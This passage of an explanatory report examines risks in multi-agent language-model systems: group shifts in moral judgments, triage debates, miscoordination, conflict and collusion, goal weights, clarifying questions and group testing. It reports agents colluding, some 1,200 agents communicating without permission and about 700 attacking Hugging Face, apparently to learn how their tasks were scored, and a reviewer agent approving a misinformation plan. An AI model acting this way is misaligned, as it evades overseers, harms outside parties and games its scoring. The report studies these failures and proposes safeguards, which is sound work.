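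Erisken and colleagues conclude that a group's answers can't be inferred from those of its members, but for groups of identical models the differences were mostly very small. They made twelve comparisons, two for each model, one with the original statements and one with reversed wording. Six showed clear differences on a statistical test and a seventh was borderline. But with thousands of answers, a test can detect trivial differences, and this one treated the six agents in a group as independent although they had usually converged. The effect size *r* was below 0.1 in ten of the comparisons; by convention, 0.1 is small and 0.5 is large.

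Groups of six different models moved further from their members' average, with an *r* of 0.42 on statements that accept harm for a greater good. They probably moved towards rejecting harm, because the models already leaned that way when alone and discussion tended to make answers more extreme. Keshmirian and colleagues' groups moved towards accepting harm. The effect also depended on wording, since *r* fell to zero when Erisken and colleagues reversed both the statements and the answer scale. A hospital that wanted to correct for a group shift in its agents therefore wouldn't know which direction to adjust them.

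Discussion might also improve decisions. In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026) ran 600 three-round debates in which two agents divided intensive-care beds, ventilators, drugs and nursing hours among eight patients. One agent had documents on an ethical theory, such as the Rawlsian view that the worst-off should come first. The other was either neutral or told to favour certain demographic groups over clinical need.

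Chaki and colleagues conclude that a pair of agents can reach a fair allocation that neither would have reached alone. Their main results don't establish this, because each agent submitted its own final allocation and the researchers scored the two separately. The two allocations often differed widely. When a Rawlsian agent debated a biased one, the worst-off patient had on average 59% of their needs met in the Rawlsian agent's allocation and 6% in the biased agent's. The Rawlsian agent had reached 67% with a neutral partner, so the biased partner may have lowered that figure. The evidence that debate produces fairness is therefore a weaker basis for a deployment decision than the evidence from either of the moral-judgment experiments.

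### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides failures by what the agents want and whether people want them to cooperate. Miscoordination occurs when agents share a clear goal but fail to act together. Conflict occurs when agents with different goals reach one outcome although another would have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. Collusion occurs when agents cooperate but people want them to compete.

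A vague goal can make a conflict look like miscoordination, though it can't cause miscoordination in this strict sense, because the definition assumes a clear goal. For example, two agents told to get the bakery a good deal appear to be on the same team. But if one prioritizes savings and the other goodwill, they are working toward different results, and better communication won't change that.

Real miscoordination can arise when the goal is clear but the prompt doesn't say which of several equally good options to choose. Driving on the left, for example, is as safe as driving on the right, provided everyone does the same. Hammond and colleagues trained two GPT-3.5 models on opposite conventions for making way for emergency vehicles. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The researchers created the conflict on purpose,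 so the failure rate is weak evidence of how often one would happen by accident. But the result shows that models can follow habits from training when their instructions leave a choice open.

Conflict becomes more likely when an agent misjudges what its own side would give up. Suppose a mill offers the bakery either 4% off for eight months or 7% off for three. On the scale from the tighter prompt, where each per cent and each month earns a point and *w* is the weight on savings, the contracts are worth

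long contract: 4*w* + 8(1 − *w*) = 8 − 4*w*

short contract: 7*w* + 3(1 − *w*) = 3 + 4*w*

A bakery that puts 70% of the weight on savings prefers the short contract, which scores 5.8 against 5.2 for the long one. An agent that has to guess the weights might treat the two aims equally and sign the long contract, which would then score 6 against 5. If the mill expects flour prices to rise, it may prefer the short contract too. The long contract would then leave both companies worse off, even though their agents had a friendly conversation.

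Evidence of conflict between language-model agents comes mostly from games. Hammond and colleagues cite one set of games in which agents share a lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the most advanced of the 15 models tested kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may do better. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as models improve, but warn that more capable agents could make conflict and collusion worse.

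Agents can collude even when their goals are precise. After German petrol stations began adopting pricing algorithms in 2017, margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors, which suggests that the algorithms had learned not to undercut each other. This evidence comes from a real market, but the algorithms were not language models. Vague goals can also lead to collusion. If a bakery's purchasing agent is told to be helpful to the supplier, it has a reason to serve both sides, and the rule against doing so at the bakery's expense may be unwritten.

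Language-model agents have cooperated against their developer's intentions in a real system too. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents communicated with one another without permission, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents seemed to attack mainly to learn how their tasks were scored.

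### Stating weights and tie-breaks

The obvious remedy for a missing weight is to state it. *AM-Bench* shows that single agents clearly do better with a complete goal, and better role descriptions helped the agents in ChatDev, though most of their failures remained. But no test yet seems to have compared groups given stated weights with groups given a vague aim, so the benefit for debates is an inference.

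Telling an agent which principle to follow does not replace specifying weights. In Chaki and colleagues' debates with a neutral partner, agents with utilitarian documents scored 5.17 on expected survival, the measure for that theory, while agents with documents on giving priority to disadvantaged people scored 5.54. The latter also protected the worst-off patient better than the Rawlsian agents did. An agent given a theory must still work out what it implies for eight patients and three beds, and these agents often did so badly.

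Tie-break rules are easier to write. Hammond and colleagues note that agents with the same preferences can coordinate if one announces its choice and the others follow, since none of them gains by lying or deviating. The bakery could add: "If two offers score within 0.1 of each other, choose the one with the earlier delivery date." This settles near-ties but not disagreements about the weights.

A precisely specified goal can still be the wrong one. In Shen and colleagues' news task, agents had to build a system that recommended 50 articles with the highest possible total views. The researchers had given false stories more views on average, so the literal goal rewarded misinformation. In 30 of 50 runs, lone agents combined a language model with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for headlines in capital letters, which partly supplied the limit on misinformation that the goal lacked. Teams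 used only a language model in 37 of 50 runs, and their systems recommended more misinformation.

The triage measure has a similar weakness. Chaki and colleagues counted a patient's need as met if the patient received any amount of the resource. That may be adequate for comparing debates, but an agent with that score as its goal could get a full score for medication by giving everyone a single dose of each drug.

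Before using a formula, a builder can therefore look for bad outcomes that would score well. For the bakery, a ten-month contract with a mill that often delivers late would get the full score for goodwill. The bakery could have the harness reject any contract with a mill whose delivery record falls below a set minimum. In the simulated towns, blocking forbidden actions worked better than penalizing them. The bakery could also let the agent refer offers that score well but look wrong to a person. Each addition takes time to write and test, and the list of limits will never be complete.

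### Letting agents ask

If an agent can ask questions, its builder doesn't have to anticipate everything. Huang and colleagues' estimates suggest that answering their agents' questions could have rescued some of the unfinished work, but would have left most constraint violations in place. This is probably because an agent notices when it doesn't know what to produce, but has no cue that a rule is missing. Clarification therefore helps least with constraint violations, the risk with the strongest evidence.

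How often agents asked clarifying questions depended more on the harness than on the model, so a company should test its own combination of the two. Telling a model to ask may not be enough. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that models prompted to ask either did so for every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. They instead trained a model, partly with a reward based on how much the user's reply raised the probability of the correct answer. This model beat the strongest outside system they tested, which was larger. But the reward requires a known correct answer, which a choice between suppliers doesn't have.

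Each question also takes someone's time. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) proposes that an agent ask only when it expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty about the goal and improve its next actions. For example, in the purchasing agent's original choice, offer A is worth 2 + 6*w* and offer B is worth 7 − 2*w*. If the agent considers every *w* from 0 to 1 equally likely, A is worth 5 on average and B is worth 6, so the agent should choose B if it doesn't ask.

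The answer changes that choice only if *w* is above 0.625, which has a probability of 0.375. Switching to A then gains 8*w* − 5, or 1.5 points on average, so asking is worth 0.375 × 1.5 ≈ 0.56 points. If interrupting the manager would lose fewer points than that, the agent should ask. If ten agents face the same choice, one of them should ask and the harness should pass the answer to all ten, because asking nine more times would add no information.

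*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) describes HiL-Bench, a benchmark that penalises agents for asking too much as well as for failing to consult a person when they should. In *LHAW* (2026), agents on long tasks can question a tool that has the complete original instructions, and the researchers vary how burdensome asking appears to be. A deployed agent may have no source of complete instructions. If the bakery's managers have never decided how much goodwill is worth, asking them will reveal the gap, but somebody still has to decide.

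### Voting before the discussion

An independent vote records what each agent would choose before the others can influence it. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) uses this approach for moral dilemmas. One agent gives a judgment from 1 to 7, reads arguments from three peers, and then judges again. The difference between the two scores shows how much its judgment changed, although some of the change could come from answering twice.

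Choi and colleagues found that a simple vote usually matched or beat debate on factual questions. There is less evidence for moral questions, but it suggests that hiding agents' first-round contributions from one another does little by itself. When Erisken and colleagues varied whether agents could see these contributions, the results changed only slightly. Collecting final ratings in private may be too late to prevent a group from shifting, since Keshmirian and colleagues did this and the groups had still shifted.

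To protect a decision from group pressure, a company would have to give weight to the votes that agents cast before they discuss it. For example, the harness could collect sealed votes on a flour contract from ten copies of a model, then open a discussion in which the agents may report only facts about the offers. An agent could change its vote only by naming the fact that led it to do so. Nobody has tested this particular rule, and it would block some good arguments along with the bad ones. It also wouldn't remove a preference that all ten copies share, though using a mix of different models might.

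### Testing the group as well as its members

Shen and colleagues recommend testing teams separately from the models they run on. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) compares the two using 100 moral cases on which people largely agree. For each case, *y* is 1 if the underlying model answers yes alone and 0 if it answers no, and *p* is the share of agents in the group that say yes. The match rate is the share of cases in which the group's majority gives the same answer as the lone model. The Brier score is the average of (*y* − *p*)² over all cases, so it also reflects changes that don't reverse the majority.

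If a lone purchasing agent chooses offer A and seven of ten agents in the group do too, the answers match and the case adds 0.09 to the Brier score. If only four do, the answers don't match and the case adds 0.36. The lone answer in this method is a single response at temperature zero, which can make an almost undecided model look certain. Running the lone agent many times and comparing its share of A's with the group's would be safer. A difference would show that being in a group changes the agents' choices, but to judge whether those choices are worse, the bakery needs cases on which its own buyers agree.

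The test should divide the work among agents as the deployed system does, because rules can get lost when one agent hands part of a job to another. The bakery could give the managing agent a rule, such as never buying from a mill with an open safety complaint, and check whether the rule reaches the agent that signs the contract. Adding a reviewer isn't a reliable fix. Shen and colleagues found that simple review steps didn't close the gap between teams and lone agents. In one software run, a reviewing agent approved a plan that maximised misinformation, although it had written a more balanced method itself.

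Group tests are expensive because six agents that talk for four rounds need at least 24 model calls for one answer, while a lone agent needs one, and a company has to repeat the tests whenever it changes the model. It can save money by screening single agents first, then running the full group only on decisions where a mistake would be serious or hard to reverse. Shen and colleagues found that structure made little difference to the gap across 90 versions of the consultancy with different sizes and reporting lines, so a company with limited funds should probably test more tasks and models rather than more organisation charts.
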